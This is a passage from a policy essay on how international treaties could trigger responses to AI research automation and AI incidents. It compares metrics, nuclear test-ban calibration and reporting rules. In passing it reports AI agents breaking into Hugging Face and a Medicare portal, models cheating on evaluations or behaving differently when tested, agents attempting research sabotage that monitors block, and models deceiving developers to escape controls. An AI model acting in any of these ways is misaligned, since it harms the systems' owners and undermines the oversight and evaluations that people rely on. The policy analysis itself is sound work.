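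Information can still get out through employees, who talk, change jobs and sometimes go to the press. One whistleblower like Jiang Yanyong inside a laboratory could reveal more than any satellite, but nobody can predict when that will happen, whereas a radioactive cloud moves at the speed of the wind. The chance of discovery, $p$ in the calculation above, also rises as an outbreak grows, but it may well fall as a laboratory replaces its staff with AI systems. Developers would also lose more by reporting honestly if the trigger required them to stop work rather than just send a warning. With a small $p$ and a large $B$, a government or company has little reason to report itself, and other states would need the right to inspect laboratories before the threshold is reached.

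## Thresholds that the developer measures

Most of the evidence that AI research is being automated stays on the developers' own computers. If a trigger were based on that automation, an outside body could still respond, but at first it would largely depend on the developer's measurements working and the developer deciding to report them.

### What the proposed metrics show

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee the work. Six groups of these metrics matter most for a trigger.

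| Group | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | How well AI systems do research tasks, alone or with people | Developers, and outside testers for models they can reach |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up, and how far it shapes major decisions | The developer |
| Researcher time | How researchers divide their day between activities such as coding and reviewing AI output | The developer |
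| Compute distribution | How much computing power goes to training, experiments, the company's own AI agents and customers | The developer; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of R&D spending | The developer's accountants |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The developer's monitoring team |

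Evaluation results are the easiest to obtain, because companies publish good ones to attract customers and staff. But real research has vaguer goals than a test and takes longer, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Test questions can leak into training data, and models may recognise a test and behave differently. Tests also stop measuring progress once models reach the top score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the analysis behind a published paper, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

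To measure researcher time, a company would run software that classifies what is on each researcher's screen. If researchers spend fewer hours writing code and more hours reviewing code that AI wrote, AI has presumably taken over some of the writing. The software misses thinking that researchers do away from their desks, and the hours would also shift if the company changed its priorities.

Compute distribution can show whether a company is devoting more computing power to its own AI agents relative to its customers. A rising share for the agents suggests more automation. But if a new model does the same work with half the computing power, the share falls even though the agents do as much as before. Total computing power can also stay nearly flat while its use shifts sharply. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model that it suspected of critical cyber capabilities, and the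 computing power going to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed.

The capital share has an exact formula:

$$\frac{\text{computing costs for R\&D}}{\text{all R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, a capital share of 80%. If AI agents replace half of the staff at no extra cost, the share rises to 4/4.5, or 89%. If the price of computing doubles instead and no staff are replaced, the share also rises to 89% (8/9). An inspector who saw only the percentage could not tell whether agents had replaced staff or computing had become more expensive.

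Subversion incidents mainly show how much oversight AI systems need, so they are at best an indirect guide to automation. The count also depends heavily on what a company treats as an incident. Anthropic uses a monitor to screen its agents' actions before they take effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or at least 21,000 that month. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people, or about 200 a month. A company asked to count attempted sabotage could start from either number, although neither measures it and they differ by a factor of about 100. Both numbers also exclude any misbehaviour that an AI system successfully hides.

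Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each metric would be for a company to share, with evaluations and productivity surveys low and compute distribution high. They suggest that companies report some of the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Under a treaty that relied on voluntary publication, companies would therefore tend to publish benchmark scores and staff opinions.

### Felt and measured speed-ups

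Staff can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

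The slowdown has since ended, because both the tools and people's skill in using them have improved. METR repeated the trial later in 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time per task with AI, and newcomers 4% less, though neither result clearly ruled out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part or had held back tasks to avoid working without AI. Measuring automation by experiment therefore gets harder as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

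Opinions and measurements still differ. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier with a previous model. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls little weight, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

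A company has already relied too heavily on a survey in a formal assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report used a survey of staff who worked with the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

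Counting output avoids relying on self-reports, but someone must then estimate the output's value. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

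A simplified calculation shows how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose that research output depends on code and on everything else, that code has a weight of one-third, and that everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by

$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

With a weight of one-fifth, the same code multiplies output by only 1.5. A treaty threshold of twice the old output would have been crossed in one case but not the other, even though both parties agreed on every line of code.

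### Past the end of the ruler

The time horizon can change greatly with the scoring method, although it looks like a better basis for a trigger because an outside organisation, METR, measures it and expresses it in hours of skilled human work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

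A scorer can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure because the model did not do the task as set, count it as a success because the model reached the required result, or exclude it. All three choices are defensible, but the highest resulting time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. Even if time horizons doubled every four months, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months.

METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest of the three figures is within the range it trusts. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached the end of that range, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

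The online critique of OpenAI's framework proposes a red line at a time horizon of two months. At 21 eight-hour workdays a month, that is 336 hours, about 21 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. To measure that far, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person two months, along with evidence that they do take that long. By the time METR had collected both, the models might well have improved.

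Another way to test research ability is to give AI systems real research questions whose answers are not yet public. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two such questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

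Two cases are too few to establish what share of research AI can do. The original researchers may also have been hard to please because they had already answered the question in their own way. But the result matches a distinction that many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues drew between carrying out research and having good ideas about it. It also shows why counting completed engineering tasks could make research look more automated than it is.

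### Would a trigger have fired in September 2026?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published unusually detailed figures on their own research, so one can ask what a treaty body would have done with them.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. Its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output.

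Later that month Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude did. It used a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

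According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached its own threshold of two years' progress in one. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If a treaty body had met at the end of September and accepted all these figures, the result would have depended on how the drafters had worded the trigger.

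| Treaty line | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI collaborates on or leads most research | More than 90% at Anthropic | Fires |
| AI leads a quarter of research | 26% at Anthropic | Fires, by one percentage point |
| AI leads half of research | 26% at Anthropic | Does not fire |
| AI completes research tasks of a few days under human direction | Reached, according to OpenAI | Fires |
| AI does one area of research with no human involvement | None at Anthropic | Does not fire |
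| AI doubles the pace of progress | Not reached, according to Anthropic; 1.5 times or more | Does not fire |

The readings look inconsistent, since a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the work might be expected to move much faster than before. A rough calculation shows why it need not. Treat the percentages as shares of the time that the work used to take, and suppose that everything Claude leads now takes no time at all. If nothing else had changed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as fast. To double the pace, Claude would also have to speed up the 64% of the work on which it only collaborates. If the remaining 10% still took as long as before, the required speed-up $s$ would satisfy

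$$0.10 + \frac{0.64}{s} = 0.50$$

which gives $s = 1.6$. Claude could plausibly have fallen short of that in August, so the index and the denial are compatible. The calculation assumes that one piece of work follows another and that shares of work match shares of time, neither of which is exactly true.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the change behind it, because the index counts only work that has crossed the boundary between AL3 and AL4. For example, each task could be scored from 0 to 100 for how independently Claude does it, with the boundary at 75. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, only 0.6% of tasks are above the boundary. Raising every score by 11 points increases the average by about a fifth, but it puts about 25% of tasks above the boundary, roughly forty times as many as before.

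OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures effort, so it is compatible with almost any pace of progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI is giving to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who runs four agents on the same problem and keeps only one result uses four times as much agent effort without making more progress.

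In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI wrote in its own post that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. The two accounts may rest on different data, but the same data can support both readings if researchers give harder tasks to better agents.

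| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80, of which 75% succeed | 20, of which 25% succeed | 65% |
| July | 40, of which 90% succeed | 60, of which 50% succeed | 66% |

In this invented example, the agents have become much better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate has barely moved. A treaty that used the overall rate would have missed the improvement.

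An index of AI's share of the work can also understate acceleration. Chan and colleagues warn that one remaining human activity, such as choosing the direction of research, could hold back a laboratory that had automated nearly everything else. Automating that activity would add little to the index but could greatly speed up the laboratory. In the earlier example, AI does 90% of a project's work 100 times faster. If AI takes over the last tenth at the same speed, the index rises by only ten points, while the project's overall speedup rises from about nine times to 100 times.

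### The readings change in November

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It had access to about 15 employees, data on computing power and staffing, and internal test scores, including those of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

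The main measurement was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A treaty trigger set at a twofold speed-up could therefore have fired or not on the same data, depending on choices that a negotiator would probably never hear about.

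Two further details of wording would matter with a result this close to the line. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the trigger counts only the part due to AI, the relevant speed-up is about

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

which is further from the line. The baseline matters too. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as measuring against progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR measured against a later period. If progress was already faster in that later period, the same pace in October 2026 would be a larger multiple of the policy's baseline, and further past the line.

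The estimate also depends on models that the public has not seen. According to thezvi, the released models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace apart from one step up, but the unreleased ones rule that out. Even an outside group with perfect information about every released model could therefore have missed the acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which came between the Opus card and METR's assessment, had reported 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer internal models.

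METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August denial in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then changed its answer in the filings for its stock market listing (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In an amended prospectus, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated 9 November, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both documents can be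 true, since the card covers one model and the amendment covers the direction of the company's research.

The date on which the trigger fired could thus be any of these:

- by 15 July, on the reading that METR considers plausible;
- in October, if one rounds METR's estimate of 1.9 up to two;
- on 10 November, when Anthropic made its determination;
- not yet, if the trigger applies only to released models.

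In the almost four months from 15 July to 10 November, AI moving at twice the old pace would have made nearly eight months of progress by the old standard. Anthropic's determination partly avoided this lag by relying on a forecast, as the nuclear accident convention does when a release is likely but has not yet happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, because it depends on the company's private plans as well as its private data.

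### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company has reasons to exaggerate how much of its research is done by AI. Investors may pay more for a laboratory whose AI is building its successor, and customers may buy the AI credited with that work. OpenAI had announced the previous autumn that it would have an AI research intern by September 2026, so failing to report one would have been embarrassing. Anthropic published its index in September, filed for its listing in October and began trading on 19 November. Outsiders should be somewhat cautious about good news from a company that is selling shares, though none of this shows that either company inflated its figures.

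When a high reading brings duties, developers have the opposite incentive, to report a low one. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down AI's role in their decisions. A company could also lower its reading without lying. If a treaty set its threshold at 30% AI-led work, managers could ask researchers to give an agent three instructions during a task instead of one at the start. Much of the work would then count as "collaborates" instead of "leads", and the index would fall even though the agents did nearly everything they had done before.

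Anthropic's willingness to report that it had crossed its own threshold is encouraging, but the consequences were fairly mild. By Rodriguez's account, the company planned that, by the time it reached the threshold, it would have made its models harder to steal and would be monitoring its own AI development. Crossing the threshold did not require it to stop research. A treaty that imposed a halt would give a company much more reason to conclude that its models fell just short of the threshold.

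Securities law may encourage companies to report honestly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's listing, observes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That could make the November determination more credible than a blog post with the same content. But investors would probably have more reason to sue over an exaggerated capability than a modestly understated one, so the law may do less to prevent understatement, which is the misreporting that would matter most for a treaty.

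Commercial secrecy gives companies another reason to hold back evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is reasonable, but it would apply even more strongly to a report that a rival government would read. Globaia adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached conclusions.

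### The dispute over 150 kilotons

States have faced a similar measurement problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each government could measure its own explosions from close by, but had to estimate the other's from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

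Seismologists used a formula of the form

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

where $m$ is the seismic magnitude, $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The value of $a$ depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a larger signal than an equal one in Nevada.

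Take $b = 0.75$ and a difference in $a$ of 0.35, which are realistic values. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would get

$$150 \times 10^{0.35/0.75} \approx 440 \text{ kilotons}$$

and would report a blatant violation by a state that had obeyed the treaty. American analysts knew that they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought that the evidence was consistent with compliance.

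The treaty's protocol required each side to share geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only once the treaty was in force. The United States would not ratify the treaty without better verification, so the data that could have settled the dispute remained unavailable.

The two governments broke the deadlock with a joint experiment in 1988. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. One method calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried close to the bomb, which required no assumptions about the rock between the continents. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so analysts could compare the distant readings with the close ones. A new protocol followed, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

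### What calibration would need in AI

The disputed constant has a fairly close equivalent in AI. Two laboratories with the same real level of automation could report different figures because they divide tasks differently, keep different records or use different models as raters. An index of 26% at Anthropic might correspond to 15% or 40% at OpenAI, and nobody has published a correction for these differences.

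Inspectors could estimate one by sampling. For example, they could draw 500 pieces of work at random from each of two companies and have a panel of experts rate each piece on Epoch's scale without seeing the company's rating.

| | AI leads, by the company's rating | AI leads, by the panel's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 26% | 18% |
| Company B | 20% | 30% |

Company A had looked more automated, but on a common standard it is much less so. The treaty body could now correct each company's figures, at least roughly. With 500 pieces of work, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the treaty body could detect a large bias but could not tell whether a company was at 24% or 26%. The drafters would need to allow for small errors, as the two powers did in 1974 when they agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

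This kind of sampling would only make the ratings consistent. Checking whether they correspond to a real acceleration requires a second method closer to the work, like the cable beside the bomb. The obvious candidate is a controlled trial in which some research projects use AI and others don't. METR's experience suggests that researchers would resist, and the company would have to let some projects run more slowly. Another option is to repeat the Kirgis study many times, with new questions and judges who had not answered them before. Either method would require access to unreleased models. Evaluators embedded in the companies could have that access, but they would also need permission to share enough evidence for other governments to trust them.

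*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a simpler measure for pacing development, perplexity, and published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Inspectors could in principle compare companies by testing their models on the same secret text. But better prediction can come from more computing power or from human ideas, so perplexity would track the pace of progress without showing how much of it came from AI.

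Calibration was easier for nuclear tests in two ways. A kiloton is a unit of energy, and both governments agreed on what it meant before they argued about how to measure it. AI research automation has no such unit, and a panel could apply Epoch's scale consistently even if the scale missed whatever makes automation dangerous. The rock under Semipalatinsk also stayed the same from one test to the next, so a correction from 1988 still worked in 1990. An AI laboratory changes its models, records and working methods every few months, so a correction that inspectors calculated in August could be wrong by November.

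## Parts of trigger design that carry over

People can tell that a laboratory's AI agent has broken into somebody else's computer without knowing how much of the laboratory's research AI does. The agent either got in or it didn't, the computer's logs will often show when, and the owner has good reason to check. Such an incident is much more like a reactor accident than like rising automation, so drafters can probably borrow a good deal from the nuclear and health treaties. The parts worth borrowing are permanent contact points, a duty to notify that starts when harm is likely, a short list of events that always require notice, the use of outside reports, notice that doesn't admit fault, and consequences agreed in advance.

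### Two break-ins in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
| Victim knew of the break-in | By 16 July, when it disclosed the attack | 10 September, when the government heard of it |

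Both incidents count as discrete events, but they differ in what outsiders could see. Hugging Face noticed the attack within five days of its start, although it could not tell whose agents were responsible. The Australian government apparently noticed nothing for 12 weeks.

Suppose a treaty had required OpenAI to notify governments within 24 hours of learning that its agents had broken into another organisation's systems. In the Hugging Face case, the notice would have been due on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. It could still have prompted other developers to check whether their own agents were doing anything similar, and other organisations to search their logs for the same intruders.

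The duty would have made more difference in Australia, where the government heard of the break-in 84 days after it happened. With a 24-hour deadline, it would have heard 9 to 39 days sooner, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and could have started checking its records that much earlier. But no duty to notify could have removed the first 44 days of the delay, because OpenAI did not know until August that it had anything to report.

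A duty to notify therefore has to be paired with a duty to look for reportable events. The health regulations require states to be able to detect and assess outbreaks as well as report them. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to record what agents do on other people's systems and to review those records promptly. If OpenAI had reviewed its records within a week, it could have told the Australian government in June.

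Two incidents at one company are a small test, and such a comparison can't include break-ins that neither the developer nor the victim has noticed.

### Somebody to answer the phone

Parties to the nuclear accident convention and the health regulations must each keep a contact point open at all hours. The closest equivalent for AI is the channel that the United States and China agreed to create when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced it on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese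 text uses "AI incidents" instead.

The channel could be most useful before anyone knows who is behind an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that AI agents inside the other's sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI took at least four days to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have spent those days wondering whether the American government had ordered the attack. An American official could have phoned to deny that, but could not honestly have ruled out an American company, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

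A phone line also needs rules about when to use it. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the agreement defines an "incident", whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one, and who will be at each end of the line. His questions concern the trigger fact and the notifier, two of the seven parts of a trigger. The short public texts specify neither and set no deadline for a call, so both governments could keep the channel open for years without ever being obliged to send a message.

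The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the first round took place in September under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the next would follow on 27 November. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also reports that the two teams discussed AI during the September trade consultations. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

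Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against its safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the summit would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have been the planned exchange, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced that officials met on 27 November, so they may have postponed the meeting or held it quietly.

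The new understanding on military AI from the summit also has an uncertain status. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the Treasury Secretary's account of it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included it. Such an understanding may influence generals, but it can't work as a trigger because nobody has agreed what would breach it or what would follow a breach.

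### Before anyone is hurt

Under the nuclear accident convention, a state may have to warn its neighbours while the radioactive material is still inside the reactor. A similar rule for AI is at least as justified, because the company that first detects a danger will often be unable to observe any resulting harm.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from a developer's servers in March. In June, somebody uses the copy to plan an attack on a water system in another country. The developer knows about the theft and the police in the other country know about the attack, but neither can easily connect the two. If the duty to report begins only when the theft has caused harm, the developer may never learn that it has to report. Gomez and Machado make this argument about stolen weights and credible threats involving weapons of mass destruction in *When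 should an AI incident trigger an international response?* By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

The main difficulty is that "likely" requires a forecast. Radiation engineers can roughly calculate where a cloud will go, but a developer can only guess what a thief will do with a model. A cautious company would therefore report many events that led to no harm. As with nuclear warnings, this is tolerable only if reporting places little burden on the company.

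Drafters can avoid some of the forecasting by listing events that always require notice, as the health regulations do for a single case of smallpox. The criteria used in the stress test of ten AI incidents already include such a list. An unauthorised break-in by a developer's own AI agents would fit well on it, since investigators can confirm that it happened without predicting anything.

A list still depends on the definitions of its items, and Gomez and Machado count "loss of control" among the risks that still lack good ones. For example, an agent that should be testing one server might try a password on the server next to it, be rejected, and return to its task. Some engineers would call this a loss of control and others an ordinary bug. Gomez and Machado would let a near miss justify an alert if it exposed a weakness that other developers or countries might share. That seems the right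 treatment for the password attempt. Nobody was harmed, but if one company's agents do this, another's may too.

### What the law requires already

European and Californian rules already require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds reporting deadlines. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

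| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| Code of Practice | The same harms, and a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Usually, though a breach such as the theft of weights can be enough |
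| SB 53 | Stolen or altered weights or loss of control, if harm follows; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, except for deception |

The AI Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed its main rules on those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

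It is doubtful whether these rules would have produced useful notice of the two break-ins. If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. But the AI Act covers models on the European market, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes agents a company was running in its own tests. Under SB 53, a report would have been due by 4 August if the incident qualified at all. Nobody died, so the best argument that it qualified would be that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and OpenAI itself would have judged whether they had.

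If OpenAI had learned of the Medicare portal break-in at any time in August, a five-day reporting deadline would have expired by 5 September, before the government heard of it. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI had learned of it on or after 26 August. Even a report made on time would have gone to the wrong place, because the European rules send reports to the EU's AI Office or national authorities in the EU, and California's send them to its Office of Emergency Services. An international duty would need to make developers tell a foreign government when their agents have been inside its systems, which neither set of rules does.

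Gomez and Machado also criticise the European rules because some of their thresholds are legal conclusions. During an incident, an engineer can tell whether model weights have left the company's servers, but not whether there has been an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a court might take several years to decide. They suggest agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand and testing them by walking through realistic incidents with the people who would have to apply them.

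Incident reporting also has some support from people who don't want AI to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that leading Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum rejected American calls for a slower pace. One of them, Gong Ke, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. A state could accept this proposal without agreeing on whether research automation is dangerous or how to define it.

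### Reports from somebody else

The World Health Organization can ask a state about a doctor's email or a newspaper story, and the state then has 24 hours to send a first reply. An international AI body, or a network of national AI safety institutes, could have the same right to ask developers about reports from victims, researchers and journalists.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how this might work. On 16 July the company disclosed that an unknown party's agents had attacked it. A body with the right to question developers could have written that afternoon to every developer with agents capable of such an attack, and first replies would have been due on 17 July. OpenAI might have replied only that it was still investigating, but it would have had to start investigating, and might have found the answer up to three days sooner than it did. Quick denials from other developers would also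 have narrowed the search, provided they had actually checked.

Outside reports matter for detecting state influence campaigns as well as break-ins. According to Gomez and Machado, some of these campaigns left no signal in any AI developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them. A reporting scheme that relied only on reports from developers would have missed them even if every developer had been honest.

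The right to ask is weaker than a right to inspect, and it depends on some outside sign to prompt the question. It would have worked in the Hugging Face case because the victim noticed. In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have had a reason to ask until the company disclosed the information itself.

### Warning without confessing

A state can warn its neighbours about a reactor accident without conceding that the convention required it to, and a state that reports an outbreak admits only that the outbreak may be an emergency. AI developers need a similar option, because their lawyers will usually want to establish who is liable before the company discloses anything.

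A first notice could be very short. It could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, what the developer has done to stop it and a phone number. The company could add that it accepts no liability and may correct the details later. If Australia had received such a message in August, it could have acted before anyone had worked out why the agents were there.

American aviation rules go further. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and a similar limit seems sensible for AI, because a rule that forgave everything a developer reported would let a careless company escape penalties just by reporting its violations. A safer rule would not treat the notice itself as evidence of fault, but would still let investigators and courts examine the facts behind it.

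Such a rule removes only some of the reasons for silence. A company preparing to sell shares may fear bad publicity more than legal action, and no treaty can stop customers from drawing conclusions from what it reports. Confidential notice to governments would help, although a government might then feel obliged to warn the public.

### Agreements in the drawer

Officials have little time to negotiate obligations during a crisis, so *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that states draft agreements in advance and keep them ready. The paper, published in March by the London think tank Chatham House, starts from the view that the United States and China will not accept binding limits on frontier AI under present conditions, but that a crisis may briefly make cooperation possible.

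The Montreal Protocol provides a precedent for drafting terms before governments are ready to adopt them. An American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of climate-warming gases, was ready years before enough governments wanted it. When they did, the draft helped them agree relatively quickly on the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

States would have to settle the scope and main duties of a ready-made AI agreement beforehand, at least in outline. The text should be modular, so that governments could use the parts that matched the crisis and amend them later. Governments should be able to apply it through existing enforcement bodies as well as new ones. Wilkinson and colleagues would add red lines agreed in advance. Crossing one would trigger a specific procedure, such as an exchange of threat reports if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon.

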